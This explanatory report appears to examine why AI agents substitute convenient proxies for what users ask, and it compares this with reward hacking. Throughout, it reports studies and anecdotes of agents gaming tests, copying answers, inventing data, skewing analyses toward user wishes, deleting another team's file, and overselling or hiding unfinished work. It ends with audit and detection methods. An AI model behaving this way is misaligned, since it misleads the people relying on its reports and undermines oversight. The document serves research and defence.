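| Form of the instruction | A formula | An ordinary word |
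| Weights updated during the task | Yes | No |
| Strength of the search | Millions of simulated steps | A look at a few columns |
| Score observed | Throughout training | None |
| Harm | The bricks aren't stacked | The manager believes something false |

The designers made the mistake in the robot's case, because they gave it only a formula, which did not show that they wanted a stack. The manager's word, "frustrated", was vague but referred to the right thing, and the agent introduced the bad measure. A formula also ranks every outcome in advance, so an outsider can compare it with the designers' objective, whereas "frustrated" allows several acceptable rankings.

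Reward misspecification can cause failures even when a model's weights are not updated. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers can lower true quality, and language models can fail at tasks designed for reinforcement learning without being trained on them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of simple grid games into text. In one game, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent never to take it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on a hidden measure that also penalized unsupervised shortcuts.

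That gap is weak evidence of gaming because the prompt didn't mention the goal or the rules, and a model can't follow rules it has no way to discover. Çağatan and Zhao tested this explanation in a game where the player steers a boat around a track. Telling a Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told the goal, so the missing instruction was only part of the problem. Smaller models that the researchers trained on the visible reward learned to move back and forth over one arrow on the track. Two of them ended with about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near zero.

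Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so the robot's designers have reason to worry about more optimization. The firm's agent, by contrast, did too little work. If it had spent another ten minutes reading messages, it might have noticed the confirmations and chosen a better measure.

The firm's agent also saw no score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define gaming as behavior that users or developers did not intend and that scores highly under an evaluation function. On a strict reading, the agent's behavior can't meet this definition, because nothing evaluated its report. The behavior could qualify if the manager's approval counts as an evaluation, since a clean percentage is likely to please a manager who doesn't ask where it came from.

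The difference in harm is smaller than it appears in the table. Reinforcement learning can also create false beliefs. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that people were training to grasp an object by judging its behavior on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to have grasped the object. Conversely, a false belief can lead to a bad outcome when somebody acts on it, as when the manager withdraws a harmless update.

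*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes this connection for an agent that has the right reward but a wrong model of how the world responds to its actions, and so ranks two policies in the wrong order. For every such mistake, there is a wrong reward that would cause the same misranking in an agent with a perfect model. For example, a manager who wrongly believes that an update frustrates customers will make the same choice as one who dislikes the update. The converse doesn't always hold. If reward depends only on which action an agent takes, and the policies being compared choose actions without regard to the state, a wrong reward can reverse their ranking but a false belief about consequences cannot.

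### Are they the same failure?

Someone who thinks that proxy substitution and reward misspecification are one failure could argue as follows:

1. In both cases, a proxy takes the place of what a person wants.
2. In both cases, some process selects behavior by how well it does on the proxy.
3. The proxy ranks some options differently from the person, so the process selects a worse one.
4. Failures with this structure are the same failure.

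The premise that a proxy replaces the goal is easy to accept for the robot, whose instructions contained the wrong quantity, but the manager's request contained no proxy. A defender of the argument could use Krakovna and colleagues' broad notion of a task specification, which includes the environment and everything the designers failed to consider. The firm's specification would then be the word "frustrated" and a database with a column for replies but none for frustration. This would support the premise, but it would also make nearly every request in ordinary language misspecified, including the many that agents answer well.

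The premise about selection is the hardest to defend. An agent isn't optimizing a reward while it answers one vague request. It doesn't try out measures to see which gives the highest reply count, and it would have reported a fall in the count as readily as a rise. The firm's agent uses the reply count as a proxy for frustration because doing so saves effort, whereas the robot's proxy, the height of the brick, also drove its behavior.

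The defender can answer that the selection happened earlier, in training. If training rewarded the model for complete and confident answers, it may have learned to produce them even when a question needed more work, and some evidence suggests that this kind of training makes gaming more common. But this is a different claim, because the misspecified reward is now the one the developers used in training, and counting replies is one of its later effects.

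The premise about rankings assumes that the manager has a definite view of which answers are better. People often don't, as disputes over how to measure fairness and socioeconomic status show. The argument can still hold, because it requires only a comparison on which all acceptable definitions agree. In the confirmations example, the reply count rose by 30 percent, while frustration would be unchanged under every acceptable definition.

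One objection to the last premise is that the agent could have asked what the manager meant. The robot had nobody to ask, so only its designers could fix the problem, by changing the reward. For an agent, asking can sometimes be enough, and the database agent in Li and colleagues' experiment was right far more often when it could question the user. Because the remedies are so different, the two failures seem to deserve different names.

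An agent that can ask for clarification and chooses not to makes a mistake that the block-flipping robot couldn't make. One could object that the ability to ask reflects how the agent was built, not the kind of failure. Some reinforcement learning researchers already treat a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as the goal itself, and a robot built on that principle could also ask for clarification. The objection is fair for future robots, but the block-flipping robot had no way to ask.

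The argument therefore holds when someone gives an agent a score and lets it search. It is weaker when the agent searches for a pleasing result without an official score, and it applies to a single convenient choice only if training caused that choice. In practice, limiting the search can protect a scored run, but it would not help with an agent that made one bad choice and stopped.

### Where the earlier cases belong

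The cases in the earlier sections range from a single choice to searches that lasted for days.

| Case | Who chose the proxy | Search | What the agent could see | Resemblance to a misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply counts for frustration, job postings for demanding jobs | The agent | Little or none | No score | Weak |
| An index built from convenient items | The agent | Usually unknown | No score, unless it compared results | Weak or unclear |
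| Invented data in place of a missing file | The agent | Little or none | Instructions that treated quitting as failure | Partial |
| A model that labels by angry words | Usually nobody deliberately | None | Sometimes a sample of labels | Weak |
| The most favorable of many analyses | The agent, or a user who asks for significance | Up to thousands of analyses | Estimates and p-values | Strong |
| Copied answers and repeated submissions | The people who wrote the score | Up to hundreds of attempts | The score | Very strong |
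| Surprise as a sign of a worthwhile finding | The system's designers | Hundreds of hypotheses | The change in a model's answers | Very strong |

The scored runs match reinforcement learning on nearly every point, except that the agent's weights stay fixed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, both of which occur among these runs. In the first, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, as when a safety benchmark gave high marks to models that refused nearly everything. The designers then have to change what they reward. In the second, the scoring rule may be reasonable, but the environment has a flaw the agent can exploit, as when Codex copied correct answers that the researchers had left accessible. Hiding the answers fixes this without changing the scoring rule.

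A search through many analyses is an intermediate case. Even if nobody tells the agent to maximize significance, once it compares p-values and keeps the best, the same selection arithmetic applies as in a scored run. The agents that invented data had no score to raise, but their instructions described quitting as a failure. That pressure mainly affected whether they disclosed the invention, so it acted more like a reward on what they reported than on what they did.

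The labeling model doesn't select anything, and its errors don't usually come from gaming. But those errors can be exploited if the firm uses the labels as a reward function. Suppose the firm trains a chatbot to answer support messages and rewards it whenever the model labels the customer "not frustrated". If the labels depend on angry words, the chatbot can earn reward by persuading customers to phrase their complaints politely, or by ending conversations before they swear. This can happen even though the labels are as accurate on last year's messages as they were before.

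## Why agents do it: ambiguity, limited skill or trained habit

The firm's agent may have counted replies and called the result frustration because the word "frustrated" was too ambiguous, because the agent lacked the skill to build a better measure, or because training gave it a habit of producing work that looks successful. The firm needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. For example, a better definition of "frustrated" won't help if the agent can't apply it.

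If ambiguity is the cause, clearer requests should remove the problem. If the agent lacks skill, it should make mistakes even when the request is clear, but those mistakes should not consistently push the result in one direction, and they should become rarer as models improve. If training instilled a habit, the mistakes should make the result look better than it is and continue after someone corrects the agent.

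A mistake can make the result look better without exaggerating an effect. The reply count would have let the agent hand in a complete and confident answer even if it had shown no change. An agent that only lacked skill would sometimes make the opposite mistake, such as reporting that a sound analysis had failed.

The cause also affects whether the behavior counts as proxy substitution. An agent that tried to classify the messages and failed made an ordinary mistake, but using a convenient measure out of habit fits the definition even if the agent never reasons about the choice.

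### How much clearer requests help

Some of the best evidence for ambiguity as a cause comes from data analysis. Agents in *SciIntegrity-Bench* rarely substituted another calculation when the instructions defined an index exactly. The database agent that Li and colleagues tested was right about three times as often when it could ask what the user meant. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios, found that the models' behavior depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

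Models' accounts of their cheating conflict, so they don't settle whether the models misunderstood the task. The models that UK AISI questioned often described the cheating as permitted, while those that METR tested in 2025 disavowed it.

A stronger test is to forbid the shortcut and see whether the model still takes it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this in all eight of their settings. Besides the customer-support and missing-article tasks, these included:

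- An email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one, and the researchers compare how often the model hides it with how often it hides a similar message about a different product.
- A sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale.
- A programmer has to pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. The researchers ran this with easy and hard problems.
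- A multiple-choice question offers the most points for an answer that is incorrect or, in another version, for an action that conflicts with what developers want.

Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Explicitly banning the relevant shortcut lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The ban nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made much less difference in the programming settings.

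The fall is consistent with ambiguity, but the instruction may have suppressed a habit rather than cleared up a misunderstanding. The gaming that remained is harder to explain by ambiguity, since the models had been told exactly what not to do. The missing-article task is stronger evidence of ambiguity. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7 percent. Many of the models had apparently been unsure whether they could leave an answer out.

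A ban also requires someone to foresee the shortcut. The manager can write "don't count replies" only after thinking of reply counts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore varied how much the prompt disclosed about the available exploits, to test whether warning about some exploits also prevents others. The method places detectable exploits in programming tasks, so a program can count the cheating without a human or another model judging it.

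### Mistakes on well-defined questions

Questions that leave little room for misunderstanding help show how much limited skill could explain. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis tests from economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a specific hypothesis, a dataset and a description of the data. It has to choose a statistical method, run it in R, and report a p-value and a decision. The reference answers come from expert analyses that the researchers reran.

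The benchmark scores the decision and the p-value separately. To compare p-values, it converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard errors from zero that would produce it:

$$z(p) = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p/2)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An answer passes the strict test if the decision is right and its z-score is within 0.5 of the reference. If the correct p-value is 0.03, for example, any answer from about 0.008 up to the significance threshold of 0.05 passes.

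| Model | Right decision, easy tasks | Right decision, hard tasks | Strict test, easy tasks | Strict test, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 37.5% | 36.3% | 13.2% |
| The same Qwen model after training on statistics (Fisher-R1-7B) | 87.0% | 63.4% | 65.7% | 30.6% |

GPT-5.4 did only slightly better on the hard tasks than random guessing, which would make the right decision half the time. These tasks include methods that need careful assumptions, as well as datasets to which the researchers had added problems. The untrained Qwen model scored below 50 percent partly because unusable answers count as wrong.

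Training on simulated statistical problems brought a small model up to GPT-5.4's level, as we would expect if limited skill were the cause. However, much of the gain came from the model simply finishing more tasks. Across a single run of each task, operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while errors in choosing a method fell only from 50 to 29.

One of GPT-5.4's mistakes shows why limited skill and trained habit are hard to tell apart. The agent was asked whether the number of mutations in a tumor was associated with the purity of the tissue sample. It noticed a few extreme values, ran a linear regression anyway and reported a significant association. A rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant association. The agent may not have known that the outliers invalidated its method, or it may have known and used the regression because it gave a clear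 answer. The benchmark scores false discoveries and missed effects the same way, so its scores don't show whether one kind of error was more common.

### When accurate models change their answers

A model that answers a neutral question correctly but gets it wrong under pressure doesn't lack the necessary skill. Allen and Peterson (*Intelligence Without Integrity*, 2026) used this idea to separate inability from bias. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. Because they created the data, they knew the true effects. By the end of the simulation, the mergers had raised prices by about 8 percent in cardiology, 10 percent in maternity and 7 percent in emergency care, and had not changed prices in the other three departments. The average increase across all six was 4.17 percent.

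Fourteen models analyzed the data under three prompts. The neutral prompt asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began with "I want to show that", followed by the claim that they do or the claim that they don't. Most models made 30 attempts per prompt. Repeating the experiment with the same data relabeled as shops and revenue produced the same overall pattern.

To measure how far a model gave way, they compared its average estimate under the neutral prompt, $\mu_N$, with its average under the prompt for no increase, $\mu_P$:

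$$C = \frac{\mu_N - \mu_P}{\mu_N}$$

Their formula also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A model that lowers its estimate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent has a $C$ of 0.75, and one whose estimate doesn't change under pressure has a $C$ of 0. The researchers averaged $C$ across departments.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the ones that shifted their estimates most toward what the user wanted. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all sharply lowered their estimates when the user wanted to see no increase. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and easier to sway. This is the opposite of what we would expect if limited skill caused the errors, since they followed the user's wishes and grew with capability.

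The formula may exaggerate the pattern. In the three departments where prices didn't change, an accurate model's neutral estimate should be close to zero. If that estimate moves from 0.1 percent to 0, $C$ equals 1, the same as if the model had found a real effect of 10 percent and then reported 0. But the overall estimates of the leading models also fell sharply, so the formula can't explain the whole result.

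Allen and Peterson suggest that a skilled analyst sees more ways to analyze the data and is also better at inferring what the user wants. Training that rewards answers people like could then encourage the model to act on that inference. This would be a trained habit, but the models may also have simply followed instructions, since the prompts openly asked for a conclusion. The experiment shows that accurate models can skew an analysis, but not that they do so when a manager asks a neutral question. Rogero finds that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

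### What reinforcement learning adds

If training causes the habit, models should game more after the relevant training than before it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made one model by training the other with reinforcement learning that rewards success on tasks such as math and programming problems. In every pair, the trained model's rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher than the original's.

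The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of models trained in this way. Excluding that pair, the smallest increase was 56 percent. Averaged across models, gaming rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the other settings. Coding problems are common in this kind of training, so the difference is consistent with models carrying over behavior that training rewarded.

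However, part of the increase reflects skill at gaming, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach a point where they could cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded cheating itself or taught a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

The researchers compared high and low reasoning effort in six models. All six gamed more at the high setting, although the difference was clear for only three. If carelessness were the main cause, more reasoning should have reduced the gaming.

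Experiments that train a model to cheat provide more direct evidence that such habits spread. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that would do little harm. On new tasks where cheating would do serious harm, its rate of successful cheating rose from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the behavior carry over.

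*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a more realistic version, in which researchers trained a model comparable to Anthropic's Opus models on many production environments with exploitable flaws. This was meant to approximate what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. The model learned to reward hack, and the effects extended beyond the training environments.

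Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward gaming. Fisher-R1's training based 90 percent of the reward on how close the agent's p-value was to the correct one, and both its p-values and its decisions improved. This was possible because every simulated problem had a known answer. A developer who trains an agent to answer "are customers frustrated?" has no known answer, so the reward is more likely to depend on whether the report looks convincing. None of the eight settings in the study of reasoning models was a data analysis task, so it is still an inference that this kind of training leads agents to measure frustration by reply counts.

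### Apparent success

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that on large or hard-to-check tasks, the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He calls this apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to appear to have done well at the expense of other aims.

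For example, he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing the results of an earlier paper. It often skipped substantial parts of the work or did less than he had asked, and didn't mention this in its report. It typically skipped harder parts that it was more likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. But when he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually said at once that it hadn't.

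This fits the trained-habit explanation well. The omissions made the work look better than it was, and the model could recognize them when asked. They continued despite instructions meant to prevent them, which the model often gave excuses for not following. Greenblatt eventually found approaches that greatly reduced the problem, but they slowed the work and caused other difficulties. He suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded models for leaving out parts where they might visibly fail.

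His account is one expert's experience, and he says that his long, unsupervised runs on difficult tasks probably make the behavior more common. He also couldn't always tell a bad habit from a lack of ability. A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labeled 87 of them, or 2.4 percent, as "metric spoofing". Nobody has verified the reports, and the percentage is a poor guide to how often agents misuse measures, because users can't report a bad measure they don't notice.

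Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the behavior he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be almost completely gone. He expected similar problems to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. Answering a vague question about frustration is that kind of task, so his optimism applies less to the firm's agent than to one that writes software.

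### Reflex or pursuit of reward

According to a competing argument from August 2026, training causes such behavior, but the model is not pursuing reward or approval. Instead, it repeats habits that earned reward during training, such as ending every report on a triumphant note, whether or not they serve any purpose. The evidence given is that users can easily get Opus to agree that they dislike inflated reports but can hardly get it to stop writing them. If the model were pursuing approval, it would change its reports once it knew what the user approved of.

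The argument is also meant to explain why models that go to great lengths to cheat on tests are often cooperative in everyday work. Models that pursued reward everywhere would be much harder to use. Critics respond that models do cheat in everyday programming and, in experiments, adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Defenders of the reflex view accept that models do this when they expect a grade. Differences in supervision may also explain the contrast, since everyday sessions are often short and closely watched, while many tests leave the model alone for hours.

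The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt attributes most of the behavior to a jumble of learned motives and heuristics rather than one coherent goal, and suspects that much of it is "subconscious". Both processes may also exist in the same model. At Arcadia Impact, agents worked out the new scoring formula after researchers changed it. They were adapting to the score, so their behavior wasn't a fixed reflex.

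The difference affects what the firm can achieve by correcting the agent. If the agent pursues approval, it could choose its measure more carefully once the firm checks the measure and tells it about the check. If it counts replies out of habit, it may agree that the measure is poor and still use it again the next day.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

The newest models from some companies rarely cheat on tests designed to catch them. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) announced a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan funds this work itself but also carries out private evaluations for AI developers. For reward hacking, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the rates for the Claude models below,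 and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the rates for the two models that cheated in more than half of their runs.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so ambiguous wording alone probably doesn't explain such a wide range. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation, but the models also differ in ability, and some may be better at working out what an unclear task allows.

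The 0.8 percent isn't an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra substitutes proxies. Gray Swan describes the scenarios as "ordinary tasks" and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data, but its public description doesn't mention vague questions about data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the kinds of cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. A model could learn never to do any of this and still use reply counts to measure frustration.

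The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11 percent on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest among the models, and the next lowest was 39 percent.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter to a firm that runs agents often. If an agent had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities, its chance of cheating at least once would be $1 - 0.992^{100}$, or about 55 percent. At a rate of 4.1 percent, that chance would be about 98 percent.

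### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving agents the same vague question many times and changing one condition at a time. The researchers would simulate the firm's records, as Allen and Peterson did with hospital prices, so they would know how many customers were frustrated. The records would contain a convenient reply count and messages from which a careful agent could build a better measure of frustration.

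| Change | If ambiguity is the cause | If limited skill is the cause | If trained habit is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the firm's definition in the request | The agent stops using reply counts | The agent tries to apply the definition but makes mistakes | The agent still uses reply counts in some runs |
| Change which measure gives the clearer result | No effect on its choice | No effect on its choice | The agent tends to choose the measure with the clearer result |
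| Reject the reply count, explain why, and repeat the question with new data | The agent uses a better measure | The agent tries a better measure but makes mistakes | The agent returns to reply counts or another convenient measure |
| Use the same model before reinforcement learning | Similar rate of substitution | At least as many mistakes | Less substitution |

An agent with a habit of saving effort could pass the test in the second row, because it would take the easiest column however clear the result was. The researchers would therefore need to check the other rows too. They should also ask separate copies of the agent to classify a sample of messages using the firm's definition. If the copies do this well but the agent still counts replies after receiving the definition, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

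The causes may also interact. Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, so an agent might use a bad proxy only when the messages are too hard to classify. To detect this, the researchers would have to combine the changes, for example by giving the agent the definition with both easy and difficult messages.

The firm could make the first three changes itself, but it would need about 290 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in substitution from 30 to 20 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Only developers have the access needed to compare the model with an earlier version, unless researchers use open models such as those in the study of reasoning models.

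## Detecting and preventing substitution

The firm can prevent its agent from counting replies again without knowing why it did so the first time. It can state more precisely what it wants before the agent starts, compare the agent's measure with human judgments during the run, and audit the report afterwards. Most of these methods catch one kind of error and miss others.

### Before the analysis

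A written definition is most useful when it lists both cases that count and cases that don't. For the firm, a customer who writes "never mind, I'll do it by hand" after a single reply counts, but one who works patiently through a long technical problem doesn't. These two cases rule out the number of replies as a measure before the agent computes anything.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested how much of what a person wants can be written into such a definition. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI agent drafted detailed criteria from the answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. Nine agents then did the research and wrote it up, and a grading model applied the criteria.

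Afterwards, scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The criteria covered all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had done what they asked, and the grader agreed with every one. This agreement may have been easy to reach, since no paper met a scientist's full standard and many of the judgments were probably negative. On scientific quality and impact, the criteria covered only 75 percent of the scientists' 73 comments, and the grader agreed with 64 percent of those. For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The grader had passed the paper on this point because the paper compared its method with many earlier ones.

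An agent may not follow a definition it is given. The agents received all the conditions in advance, but none of their 135 papers met them all.

Yu, Xu and colleagues try to close this gap in *Beyond Execution* (August 2026) with requirements that software can check. Their framework is for agents that reproduce machine-learning experiments. Before a run, it records the components, data, comparisons and metrics that the original paper calls for. Afterwards, it compares the agent's numbers with the published ones, checks whether the code and logs fit the paper's claims, and searches the code for the required components.

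In 30 runs, about 93 percent executed successfully, but 17 had at least one of these failures:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed a full test | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Changed the procedure without saying so | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch |
| Replaced the method | 5 | The agent looked up matching text instead of generating answers |
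| Reversed the conclusion by running at too small a scale | 4 | A simple model beat the one the paper recommended |
| Saved correct numbers under the wrong names | 2 | The framework couldn't recognize correct scores |

The agent that replaced the method most resembles the firm's agent, because its scores matched the published ones even though it had trained nothing. This helps explain why the numerical check added so little. Without it, the framework's average score fell by only 0.7 points from 44.2, compared with 1.6 points without the search for components and 5.5 without the check of code and logs against the paper's claims. The failure counts come from the framework's own checks, so they don't show how many failures it missed.

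The framework needs a published paper to compare against, which the firm doesn't have, but two of its ideas would still help. The evidence of frustration is in the messages, so a program could check whether the agent's code ever reads them. The framework also limits what an agent may change when it runs into trouble. For example, if a computer runs out of memory, the agent may process images in smaller batches but may not shrink them. Similarly, the firm could let its agent read a random sample of messages if reading them all takes too long, but not let it switch to another measure.

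The firm should also fix the estimand, because even a good definition of frustration leaves a choice of quantities. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 customers who contacted support before the update were frustrated, and 120 of 1,500 afterwards. The share fell from 10 to 8 percent, but the number rose by 20, and an agent free to choose could report either one. Fixing the estimand prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a selective choice of statistical methods, as Bertran and colleagues found with their confirmation-seeking agents. It also doesn't stop an agent from using the reply count to measure frustration if "frustrated" is still undefined.

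When a request leaves a choice open, an agent can make it arbitrarily or in a self-serving way. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah asked two research systems to pick four of 20 datasets for testing a method. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it picked the first four on the list 82 percent of the time, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 took 18 percent of its picks from the easiest group when it had no information about difficulty, and 47 percent when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. The firm could run a similar test by shuffling the columns in its records. If the agent's measure of frustration changes with the order, the firm should choose the measure itself.

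Requiring the agent to ask about ambiguities covers those that the definition missed. Li and colleagues' database agent did better when it could question the user, but it still didn't ask about some ambiguities. The duty to ask also has to continue after the run begins. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions and found that the agent had narrowed the task without permission in 21. In 34, the agent had noticed that it wasn't meeting a requirement but recorded the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should state its assumption in the same sentence as the result, where the manager will see it.

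### While the agent works

The best direct test of a measure is to compare it with human judgments. People apply the written definition to a random sample of customers, and the firm checks whether the agent's measure separates the customers they marked as frustrated from the rest. If the measure makes some errors, the firm can use the same sample to correct the estimated share of frustrated customers. This comparison reveals a proxy that has little to do with the concept, but it can't reveal a mistake in the definition, because the labelers will repeat it.

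At least two people should label some of the same cases, since disagreements often expose gaps in the definition. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Raw agreement can be misleading when the concept is rare. If two people each mark a random 10 percent of customers as frustrated, they will agree on about 82 percent of customers, because both will usually say "not frustrated". If they instead agree on 94 percent, kappa is only $(0.94 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.67.

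Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled numerical claims in papers by AI agents using a procedure the firm could copy. One annotator worked out the labeling rules on a first batch, and the team finalized them before drawing new papers. A second annotator then read a written guide and labeled 48 claims from the new papers without seeing the first annotator's labels. The two annotators agreed on 93.8 percent of these claims, for a kappa of 0.89.

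That figure includes four labels that the first annotator changed after a review found they broke the written rules. Before the changes, kappa was 0.75. When the same annotator relabeled 20 claims from the first batch without seeing the original labels, only 75 percent of the labels matched. Even a careful person applies written rules inconsistently, so the firm should expect some noise in its own labels.

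The agent can also compare several measures. Measures of the same concept should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and differ from measures of other concepts, which they call discriminant validity. A good frustration score should correlate with cancelled subscriptions and low ratings, and only weakly with how technical the problem was. If the reply count correlated at 0.2 with giving up and at 0.7 with technical difficulty, the agent would have good reason to drop it.

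Agreement between two measures is weak evidence if they share a source of error. Reply counts and resolution times will rise and fall together because both depend on the length of the exchange. These correlations also would not have revealed the automatic confirmations that misled the firm's agent, because adding one reply to almost every ticket raises the average but hardly changes which tickets have more replies than others.

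To catch this kind of error, the agent has to compare changes over time. Epidemiologists use a negative control, which is a group or outcome that the cause under study could not have affected. The firm's negative control could be the customers who hadn't installed the update. If their reply count also rose by 0.9, the update can't be the explanation. The agent could make this comparison in a few minutes from the records it already has.

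### After the report

A multiverse report gives the results of all the defensible analyses instead of one. If the firm's agent has 81 reasonable ways to compare customers before and after the update, it runs them all and reports how many show a rise and how large the rises are. This exposes an agent that searched for a favorable result, because the manager can see when only three of the 81 analyses show a rise.

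Running many analyses doesn't expose a bad measure that they all share. All 81 analyses would show a rise in replies, and the manager would be more confident in a false conclusion. The report should therefore vary the measure as well as the statistical method. It also needs a rule for reaching a verdict from the estimates, because in the immigration study, a prompt that asked for support changed most of Claude Code's verdicts while hardly changing its estimates.

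#### Audits of traces and code

A finished report shows few of the choices behind it. To measure how much this matters, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah collected 200 cases from their two research systems for each of four problems, half with the problem and half without. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each case for the problem, using either the paper alone or the paper, traces and code together.

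| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with traces and code | False alarms, with traces and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting of results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper, and much better when it also had the traces and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require traces and code for research by AI systems. But the model is now old, and the researchers inserted some of the problems by hand, including cases of metric misuse. Problems that arise naturally may be harder to spot.

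False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the experiment, where half of the cases were bad. If only 10 of every 100 reports were bad, an auditor that catches 78 percent of bad reports and wrongly flags 30 percent of good ones would flag about 8 bad reports and 27 good ones. Fewer than one in four flags would be correct, so a person would still have to check each flagged report.

More specific questions should help. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend deciding in advance what an audit is meant to establish, instead of asking broadly whether the agent cheated. If the event is rare and easy to confirm, the auditor should accept extra false alarms to avoid missing it. One such question is whether the agent read the messages before reporting on frustration, which a person can confirm by looking at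 the code. Kirgis and colleagues also found that audits correct scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high. On a test of airline customer service, flawed and ambiguous tasks had made leading agents look much less capable than they were. They don't consider log analysis sufficient on its own, and Luo and colleagues point out that some misuse may leave no sign in the logs.

#### The integrity audit in *Into the Unknown*

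Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to audit all 135 papers from their experiment. The model received each paper with its code and logs, and judged it four times against criteria such as whether every reported number came from a recorded result. A paper failed the audit if it failed the same criterion in at least two of the four judgments.

In the audit, 114 papers failed. Of these, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Only two contained results that the agent had written directly into the code instead of computing. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra passed with 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. The other six agents never passed.

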